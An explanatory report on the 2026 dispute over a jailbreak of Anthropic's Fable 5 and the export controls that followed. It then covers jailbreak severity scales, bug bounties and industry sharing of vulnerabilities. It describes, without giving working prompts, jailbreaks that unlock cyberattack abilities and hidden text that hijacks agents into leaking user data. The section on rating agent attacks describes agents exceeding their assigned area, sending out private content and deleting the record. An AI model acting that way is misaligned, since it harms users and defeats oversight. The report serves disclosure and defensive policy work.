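Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports his explanation that officials were alarmed because Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which helps a security team understand a weakness but can also give an attacker a blueprint. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help. He also said nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the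 core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security flaw, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

Nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter by June 16. They went further than Anthropic, arguing that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the signatories are right, there was less reason to restrict Mythos to partners.

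Moussouris's opinion carries more weight than the number of signatures because she had read the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her. Signatories who defend companies for a living also had their own reasons to want the model back.

The administration described a much more serious failure. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. That contradicts both Stamos and Anthropic, which understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies had more alarming evidence, they have not made it public.

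### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a legal reason in his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

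David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published a fuller explanation on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks's charge that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks also wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and that the problem should be easy to resolve.

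People close to Anthropic deny that it refused a repair. They say the first call came with a 90-minute deadline to take the models down and no details of the threat. Both sides say that Amodei argued the bypass was minor and that Anthropic left the model up until the order came, but they disagree on whether he also refused to fix it. He could not have delivered a fix in 90 minutes, because the repair took more than two weeks.

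The two sides also disagreed about whether the government had approved the release. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of June 2, while Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Agencies had until August to create the order's review process, so in June it was not yet settled what counted as approval or what obligations a developer still had to the government after receiving it.

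Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to an administration-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. But the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic says they never raised the matter during the dispute over the jailbreak.

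Concern about foreign access helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had the abilities that Fable 5's guardrails blocked, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. The order seems to have been at least as much about who could use the underlying model as about Amazon's finding.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered, so it is hard to predict from this case how officials would treat the same finding about a developer they trusted.

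### The repair and its cost

The classifier that Anthropic trained with the government's help blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts it made or how well the classifier stops variations of the technique, which matter more to an attacker who can keep changing the method.

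CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but gives none of their results, so readers have to take its word for what the researchers concluded. If its account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the same guardrails whose failure had led the department to restrict the model. Their opinion would support Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow.

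Anthropic did not say how much more often the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the change affects one programmer in ten or one in a thousand.

The repair made Fable 5's limits more consistent and helped to end the suspension, but its security benefit was probably small. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws. Opus 4.8's guardrails may refuse some of these requests, but an attacker could also use Kimi or GPT-5.5.

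Mythos 5, the model with fewer guardrails, came back first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed its use by organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and by Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5 stayed under the controls for four more days, apparently because officials were quicker to accept a list of known users than a classifier that had to work against any user.

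Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for this limited return. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns about jailbreaking. On June 30, after Anthropic had promised to cooperate more closely on security risks and future models, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls but kept the right to reimpose them. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access.

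### Amazon's overlapping roles

Amazon had more financial ties to Anthropic than an ordinary outside tester would. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from that stake, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade.

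Amazon also earns fees when it sells Claude through Bedrock. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which together kept about 16 cents of each dollar. As a Glasswing partner, Amazon had access to a Mythos-class model before its researchers tested Fable 5.

Most of Amazon's financial interests gave it a reason to keep quiet. A shutdown would interrupt sales that earned it fees and could lower the value of its stake just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A shutdown could also help Amazon's competing models, but there is no evidence that this motivated the report. Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

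Amazon had other reasons to speak up. A cloud provider that hosts a model may share the blame if someone uses it in an attack, and Amazon needs the trust of its many government customers. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

A partner's combination of roles makes its findings harder to interpret, even when they are correct. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that relying on a few partners and suppliers could create conflicts of interest. In this case, a company with billions of dollars at stake still reported a flaw, but it is unclear how often such companies find one and say nothing, because those cases would not become public.

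### How the report reached the government

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On June 11, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

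Other accounts make the contact sound less accidental. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

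These accounts differ on who began the conversation, but in all of them the finding went to senior administration officials. None of them describes Amazon sending it first to CAISI, which had the technical staff to check it.

There seems to have been no agreed channel for such a report. Neither Glasswing's information-sharing terms nor the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, as published, specifies when a partner should go to the government or who should check a finding before officials act on it. Anthropic wrote after the suspension that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

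Without a shared standard, Anthropic's main argument had little effect. The company told officials on June 12 that other models could produce the same results, but the officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. Under an agreed procedure, CAISI could have repeated the comparison over a weekend while Anthropic restricted the disputed behavior. This might not have prevented the order, given the concerns about China, but it would have shown how much of the dispute was about the jailbreak.

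Amazon's researchers found a gap within two days of the release and Amazon told the developer, which is how joint testing is supposed to work. Other companies may now share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Partners may also hesitate to report a minor flaw if a phone call can shut down a product their own customers use.

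Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon's help and then included Amazon among the partners drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

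## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic published its draft scale for rating jailbreaks in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 returned after the suspension. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic expected a shared standard to help developers decide which findings to address first and describe the risk consistently to governments and other companies. By early November the Frontier Model Forum had released a similar scale for the whole industry.

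A rating is more useful than a pass or fail, because every guardrail can probably fail. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the successful prompts are to find or how much damage they could do, so developers still have to judge each one.

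### How the software industry rates flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *What the 10 Means on a CVSS Score* lists scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. With these bands, a software maker and its customers can discuss a flaw in the same terms.

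The current version of CVSS, from November 2023, has base measures that describe the flaw itself and stay the same over time and for every user. Other measures cover changing threats and the particular systems an organisation runs. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 may therefore matter little to a company that runs the software on an isolated machine, but many organisations rely on the base score alone.

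The main criticism of CVSS in practice is that its base score describes how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. It can help an organisation cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work, though it doesn't account for how important the affected machine is.

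The bug-bounty programme 0DIN had already built a CVSS-like score for jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of AI companies affected (weighted 25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to (30%) and the quality of the harmful answers (30%). In its worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. These results add 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, for a score of 6.95 out of 10.

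Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that the quality figure measures how much prohibited content the model produces. The formula doesn't account for whether an attacker could have found the same content elsewhere. A technique that got every model to give complete instructions on every subject would score 10, even if the instructions were in any public library. Anthropic's scale starts with the question of whether the content was available elsewhere.

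### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real problem.

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond the tools attackers already have | 4: expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
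| Breadth of capability gain | 0: works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

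Capability gain measures how much hacking expertise a jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with AI models it requires. A jailbreak that only an AI specialist can operate, but that produces attacks that would impress a professional hacker, scores high on capability gain and low on ease. Capability gain is lower when the answers are unreliable. For example, if only one in ten exploits works and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

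The developer adds the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, the most serious level, while the kind of database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0, the least serious.

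The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic allows a developer to raise if the scores seem to underestimate the danger. One reason to raise it would be that the jailbreak produced a single very dangerous result, such as finding a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak was narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that the weakness will take a long time to repair, or that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

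This rule prevents a developer from arguing for a lower total. But it fits awkwardly with the stop at zero, because a jailbreak that adds nothing by itself could still be a useful step in a combination. A developer that follows the steps in order would rate that jailbreak as informational before considering the combination.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to log their activity. It became public on December 10, 2021, with a CVSS score of 10, and attackers were trying to exploit it within hours, according to the security company CyCraft.

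Anthropic gives examples in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In the two set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is large because the jailbreak gives an attacker a way into systems that their owners don't know are exposed. Another example has the model do the same thing today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

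The CVSS base score would be 10 on both dates because it rates the flaw, and a server that still has the flaw is in as much danger as ever. Anthropic's scale rates what the jailbreak adds, which is less by the later date because an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find the flaw.

A jailbreak's rating is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment. The rule against lowering a level applies to the total from one assessment, so a jailbreak rated CJS-3 in July can still be rated CJS-0 when someone reassesses it in December.

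### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework also deals only with cyberattacks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to provide a common way to measure how serious jailbreaks are and to help developers identify which weaknesses need attention. Version 1.0 is provisional, and the Forum is taking comments on it until December 21.

The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each:

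| Component | Category | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as the model could make without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesigning the jailbreak |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Experts must keep guiding the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
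| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Requires heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The severity and likelihood scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use.

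For example, criminals already sell cheap denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until it stops working. A jailbreak that gets a model to carry out an ordinary one therefore has a capability gain of zero. It would score higher if the model's attack were better than those for sale. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. The developer should still deal with it, but through its normal usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

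Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped to write it. One difference is that, to define the top score for capability gain, Anthropic compares the results with what experts can do, while the Forum compares them with what the same model could do without safeguards. For the most capable models, the two comparisons will usually lead to the same score.

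A jailbreak of a weaker model could restore everything the model can do, which fits the Forum's description of a 3, but add nothing to the tools already available, which fits its description of a 0. The lower score is presumably correct, since the framework is about what a jailbreak adds.

### One invented jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account finds a jailbreak for a new model in an afternoon. With one prompt, it lets a beginner get the model to find unknown flaws in a popular make of office router and write working exploits for them. The model does this as well as it could without safeguards, and no other public model or tool can do it. The jailbreak doesn't work on any other product, and the researcher reports it only to the developer.

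| | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Low, but above 0, because it works on several flaws | 0, because it works on one target |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | The top score | 3 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0 or the top score, depending on the reading | Probably 1 or 2, because it is cheap to find but not published |

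The Forum's total would be 7 or 8 out of a possible 12. Anthropic's total is harder to settle because two of its descriptions of discoverability fit the case. A trusted reporter is keeping the technique confidential, which suggests a 0, but the technique may be so easy to find that it is effectively public, which suggests the top score. The top score seems better, since a criminal could also find the technique in an afternoon.

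Giving confidential findings a 0 would also tempt researchers to publish jailbreaks if a higher rating brought a larger reward or a faster repair, because publishing alone could raise the rating. The Forum's framework has less of this problem because its lowest score depends on the cost and access needed to find the technique.

Both scales give the narrow technique few points for breadth, although it could expose thousands of offices. Anthropic's developers could correct for this by raising the level, because the model has found serious, previously unknown flaws in a widely used product. On the Forum's scale, the high capability gain should keep the final rating from falling too low. The Forum's correction is more predictable because it doesn't depend on a developer choosing to make it.

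### What happens when other models catch up

If another company then released a model that could attack the same routers without a jailbreak, the capability gain would fall to zero on both scales. The jailbreak would no longer need an urgent response, even though nobody had repaired the routers or the guardrail.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos. That difference is small enough to be chance. In a test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%.

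A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write Chrome exploits would have had a large capability gain in June, but would have little or none now, measured against GLM-5.3. A falling rating can therefore mean that the world has become more dangerous, so average ratings are a misleading way to track the safety of AI models.

The alternative, a fixed baseline such as the tools available in mid-2026, would make ratings comparable over the years. But it would soon fill developers' lists with urgent findings about abilities that every free tool had. Frontier Model Forum staff similarly noted in their February report on cyber risks that an advanced ability may later become a routine part of defence. The moving baseline is better for deciding what to repair this week.

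It still needs clearer rules about which existing tools to compare with. Suppose two companies' models have the same dangerous ability and both can be jailbroken. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can rate their own jailbreak as zero. Counting only what other models do with their guardrails on would prevent this. Anthropic's comparisons in the Fable 5 dispute met that test, because the other models found the flaws without any bypass. An open-weight model would have to count at its full ability, since users can remove its guardrails.

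Anthropic's definition also refers to "widely available" models without explaining whether that includes a model that is free to download but needs very expensive hardware. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that companies might resolve by harmonising their practices. The two scales bring companies closer to agreeing on the principle, but developers would also need to publish which tools they compared a jailbreak with, and when, to make individual ratings comparable.

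### The problem with adding scores

The scores on both scales are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A jailbreak with a 2 for scope is broader than one with a 1, but not necessarily twice as broad. Adding the scores treats a point on one axis as worth the same as a point on any other. Critics have long objected to CVSS for the same reason.

Two jailbreaks can have the same total score under the Forum's framework but differ in how dangerous they are. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery totals 4, as does one that scores 1 on all four measures. The first gives a skilled group nearly the full power of an unguarded model against one target, while the second gives a wider group slight help with a few tasks. If the single target is a power company's control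 system, the first is much worse. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from AI Frontiers, similarly argues that jailbreaks of limited scope are still dangerous in high-risk areas.

Adding the points is defensible because Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic "in spirit". If every point multiplied the risk by the same amount, adding the points would be correct, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers they represent. For example, if each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak with four more points than another would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, times as serious.

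This is also why zero capability gain needs a special rule. A jailbreak that adds no capability causes no extra harm, whatever the other factors are, but its total will still be high if the other scores are high. The rule fixes this, the most obvious failure of adding scores. The Forum goes further by letting capability gain limit the final rating across the whole scale, which should separate the two jailbreaks that both total 4.

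But neither Anthropic nor the Forum has shown that a point for discoverability multiplies the risk as much as a point for capability gain. Showing this would take records of how attackers had used many jailbreaks, and few such records are public. Until more are published, the levels are best read as structured judgements. A CJS-4 jailbreak is probably worse than a CJS-2, but nobody can say how many times worse.

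A scale can also rate severity without adding up scores. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates attacks on AI agents, which can use tools and take actions for a user. It checks each action an agent took against an ordered series of tests, such as whether the agent went beyond its assigned area or did something irreversible. The worst action sets the attack's level, from 0 to 6. Level 6 is for sequences of actions that escalate, as when an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it.

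In the researchers' tests, one defence that had reported no successful attacks still let an agent act outside its assigned area. A panel of AI judges mostly agreed with the scores calculated by fixed rules but tended to miss the escalating sequences. This method rates harm only after it appears in an agent's records, so it can't replace an early rating of a jailbreak nobody has used yet.

It could account for where a model is used, which neither jailbreak scale does. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS leaves each organisation to adjust for this, and most don't.

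### Who assigns the rating

Anthropic's draft leaves the scoring to the developer, which can most easily reproduce a finding but also has the most to lose from a high rating.

The rule against lowering a total gives limited protection, because a developer can use its judgement earlier in the scoring. If it rates the capability gain 0 instead of 1, the scoring ends. Anthropic's dispute with Trajectory Labs over Fable 5.1 was about a similar judgement, whether the model had contributed anything a weaker one couldn't. Anthropic was also assessing its own product when it wrote in September that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.

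In the June dispute over Amazon's jailbreak, the scale would have given Anthropic and officials a single score to argue about, which CAISI could have checked. That would have been much better than arguing about whether a jailbreak is "minor", but it would not by itself have settled the dispute. Anthropic would probably have given the jailbreak a capability gain of zero, and officials would have scored it much higher.

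The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI developers to software companies rating their own flaws, as some do, and its author expects the same trouble with credibility. The author would prefer the work to move to a broader body, such as the Coalition for Secure AI or OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The project's founding members include the newsletter's author and people from the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The system covers many kinds of weakness in AI, including corrupted training data, so it would need a more specific part for jailbreaks.

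Others objected to Anthropic's role. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked academics, civil society and governments to criticise it. The Forum's framework partly addresses the objection because it no longer belongs to one company, but the Forum's members still build the models it will rate.

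Anthropic's draft names nobody to settle disagreements over a score. The Forum would struggle to do it because it has no power to inspect its members' models. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would be better suited, since both have tested unguarded models and neither sells models. Either would need the developer's cooperation and enough time. AISI had too little time to finish testing Fable 5 before its release.

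### What a rating leads to

Anthropic presents its levels as a way to communicate risk, not as a timetable for repairs. A CJS-3 rating shows officials that a developer considers a jailbreak serious, but doesn't oblige the developer to repair it within a week or withdraw the model in the meantime. The Forum's clearest instruction is that developers should handle jailbreaks that score zero through their ordinary procedures. Developers still decide how quickly to act on higher scores.

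Resilient Cyber reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency replaced the CVSS-based rules for how quickly federal agencies must repair flaws. The new rules use a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, after years of complaints that CVSS ignored whether attackers were using a flaw and whether the affected system was exposed.

Neither jailbreak scale has a score for actual use by attackers. The best evidence of such use would come from developers' monitoring, which can show whether other accounts are trying the same technique. A narrow jailbreak that a criminal group is already using may deserve a faster response than a broad one that only its finder knows about. Developers could consider actual use when they decide what to fix first, but outsiders can't check it without seeing some of the monitoring records.

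No government seems to have adopted either scale by early December 2026. A government that did could ask for CJS ratings in reports about new models, or treat a CJS-4 rating as grounds for restricting a model. The second use would be risky while developers rate jailbreaks of their own models, because a company that expected a CJS-4 to lead to restrictions would have a strong reason to choose CJS-3. A government that wants to attach penalties to the levels should first arrange for someone other than the developer to assign them.

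## Reporting weaknesses and sharing them between companies

A developer can rate and fix a jailbreak only after learning about it. Contracted red teams report what they find as part of their job, but outsiders first have to find someone at the company who will accept a report.

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, but paying for jailbreaks is recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic began testing such a process that month with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies.

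### Bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI now run permanent bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Researchers apply, and Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, and it alone decides what to pay.

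In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The April rules, published in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt to get answers to all five of the company's questions in a new chat without triggering its moderation system. Only the first person to succeed could earn the full reward.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension, it opened a channel on HackerOne where anyone can report a suspected cyber jailbreak of the model without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Gray Swan separately runs a bug bounty for Anthropic's cyber safeguards.

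| | Anthropic's biology bounty | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Can the finder publish? | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | No; the April terms put all prompts, answers, findings and messages under an NDA | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
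| Can the finder tell other developers? | Only with Anthropic's consent | The NDA includes no clear exception | Yes |

These programmes pay only researchers who agree to keep quiet, so those who want to publish have to work for free. Secrecy is easier to justify for biology than for cyberattacks, because nobody can patch the human body after instructions for a pathogen become public. That is a reason to keep the instructions secret, but the NDAs also stop accepted researchers from announcing even that they found a jailbreak and that Anthropic fixed it.

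OpenAI pays more for the worst ordinary security flaws than for biology jailbreaks. In November it raised the maximum reward for an exceptional critical finding to $172,000, including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Other critical flaws in its main products earn a base reward of up to $30,000, which is less than the top prize for a biology jailbreak.

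OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it reveal a user's data. To qualify, the hijacking has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), though OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. A researcher who finds a serious cyber jailbreak between campaigns therefore has no obvious place to report it.

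### What happens after a report

Anthropic announced on June 30 that it was creating a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards with officials for testing. Amazon's report in June had reached the White House without any such procedure.

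Anthropic has not promised to fix less severe jailbreaks by any particular time. Its promise for the most severe ones takes effect only once it has confirmed their severity, and it has set no time limit for that confirmation. Constant monitoring means an urgent report shouldn't sit unread over a weekend, but the finder still can't know when to expect a fix.

### Legal protection for the finder

Researchers usually have to break a developer's rules to find a jailbreak, because its usage policy forbids asking for harmful content. The developer could close their accounts or take legal action. Security researchers face a similar problem, so many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly.

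Anthropic makes such a promise in the policy for its ordinary security bounty, which it updated on HackerOne in May 2026. It says it will acknowledge reports within three business days and will not take legal action over good-faith research, though it alone decides what counts as good faith. But Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from this bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address. It is unclear whether the safe harbour covers people who do so. Researchers in the biology bounty are in a stronger position because Anthropic has authorised their testing.

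No company's safe harbour binds prosecutors or other companies. A researcher who tries one technique on four developers' models needs permission from all four.

### When one technique works on several models

Researchers have good reason to try a technique on more than one model. Of the 500 expert-guided attacks in the July tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 116 therefore worked on both, though not necessarily for the same kind of harm.

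If a researcher reports one of these attacks only to Google, and Google blocks it, an attacker can still use it on Grok. The fix may even make the danger harder to notice, because Google would consider the problem solved. The other developers need to know about the technique, and knowing how somebody stopped it would also help them. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently had defences that the other two companies lacked.

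Anthropic's rules conflict on whether researchers can freely report a shared weakness to other companies. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in its systems, encourages researchers who find a problem in several AI services to report it to each company separately. In the biology bounty, where a shared weakness could do the most harm, researchers need Anthropic's permission before telling other companies.

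### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also warn one another directly. The information-sharing agreement that all the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 deals with risks to national security and public safety, mainly from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information:

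| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Groups trying to break into or manipulate models, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

The Forum had tried a simpler form of sharing before the signing. For example, when Anthropic published research on several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other member companies.

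The Forum's staff and the companies' lawyers spent a year defining what members could share and setting up legal protections. Members exchange the material confidentially, under rules meant to protect their intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. He also wanted to know when information a company volunteers to a government agency might become public.

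There is little public evidence of how much the members use the agreement. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts. It did not report how many jailbreaks the members had shared, how quickly they had shared them or whether anyone had fixed a model as a result.

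The best-documented use concerns copying. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Copying is partly a safety problem, since the copy can gain the original's abilities without its guardrails. It also costs all three companies money, so they have a strong shared interest in stopping it. Companies may be less eager to share jailbreaks of their own models, because that gives rivals evidence of a weakness.

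The agreement also leaves out some of the developers that most need warnings. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's comparison, is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any Chinese developer. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, but it doesn't seem to have announced any participants since.

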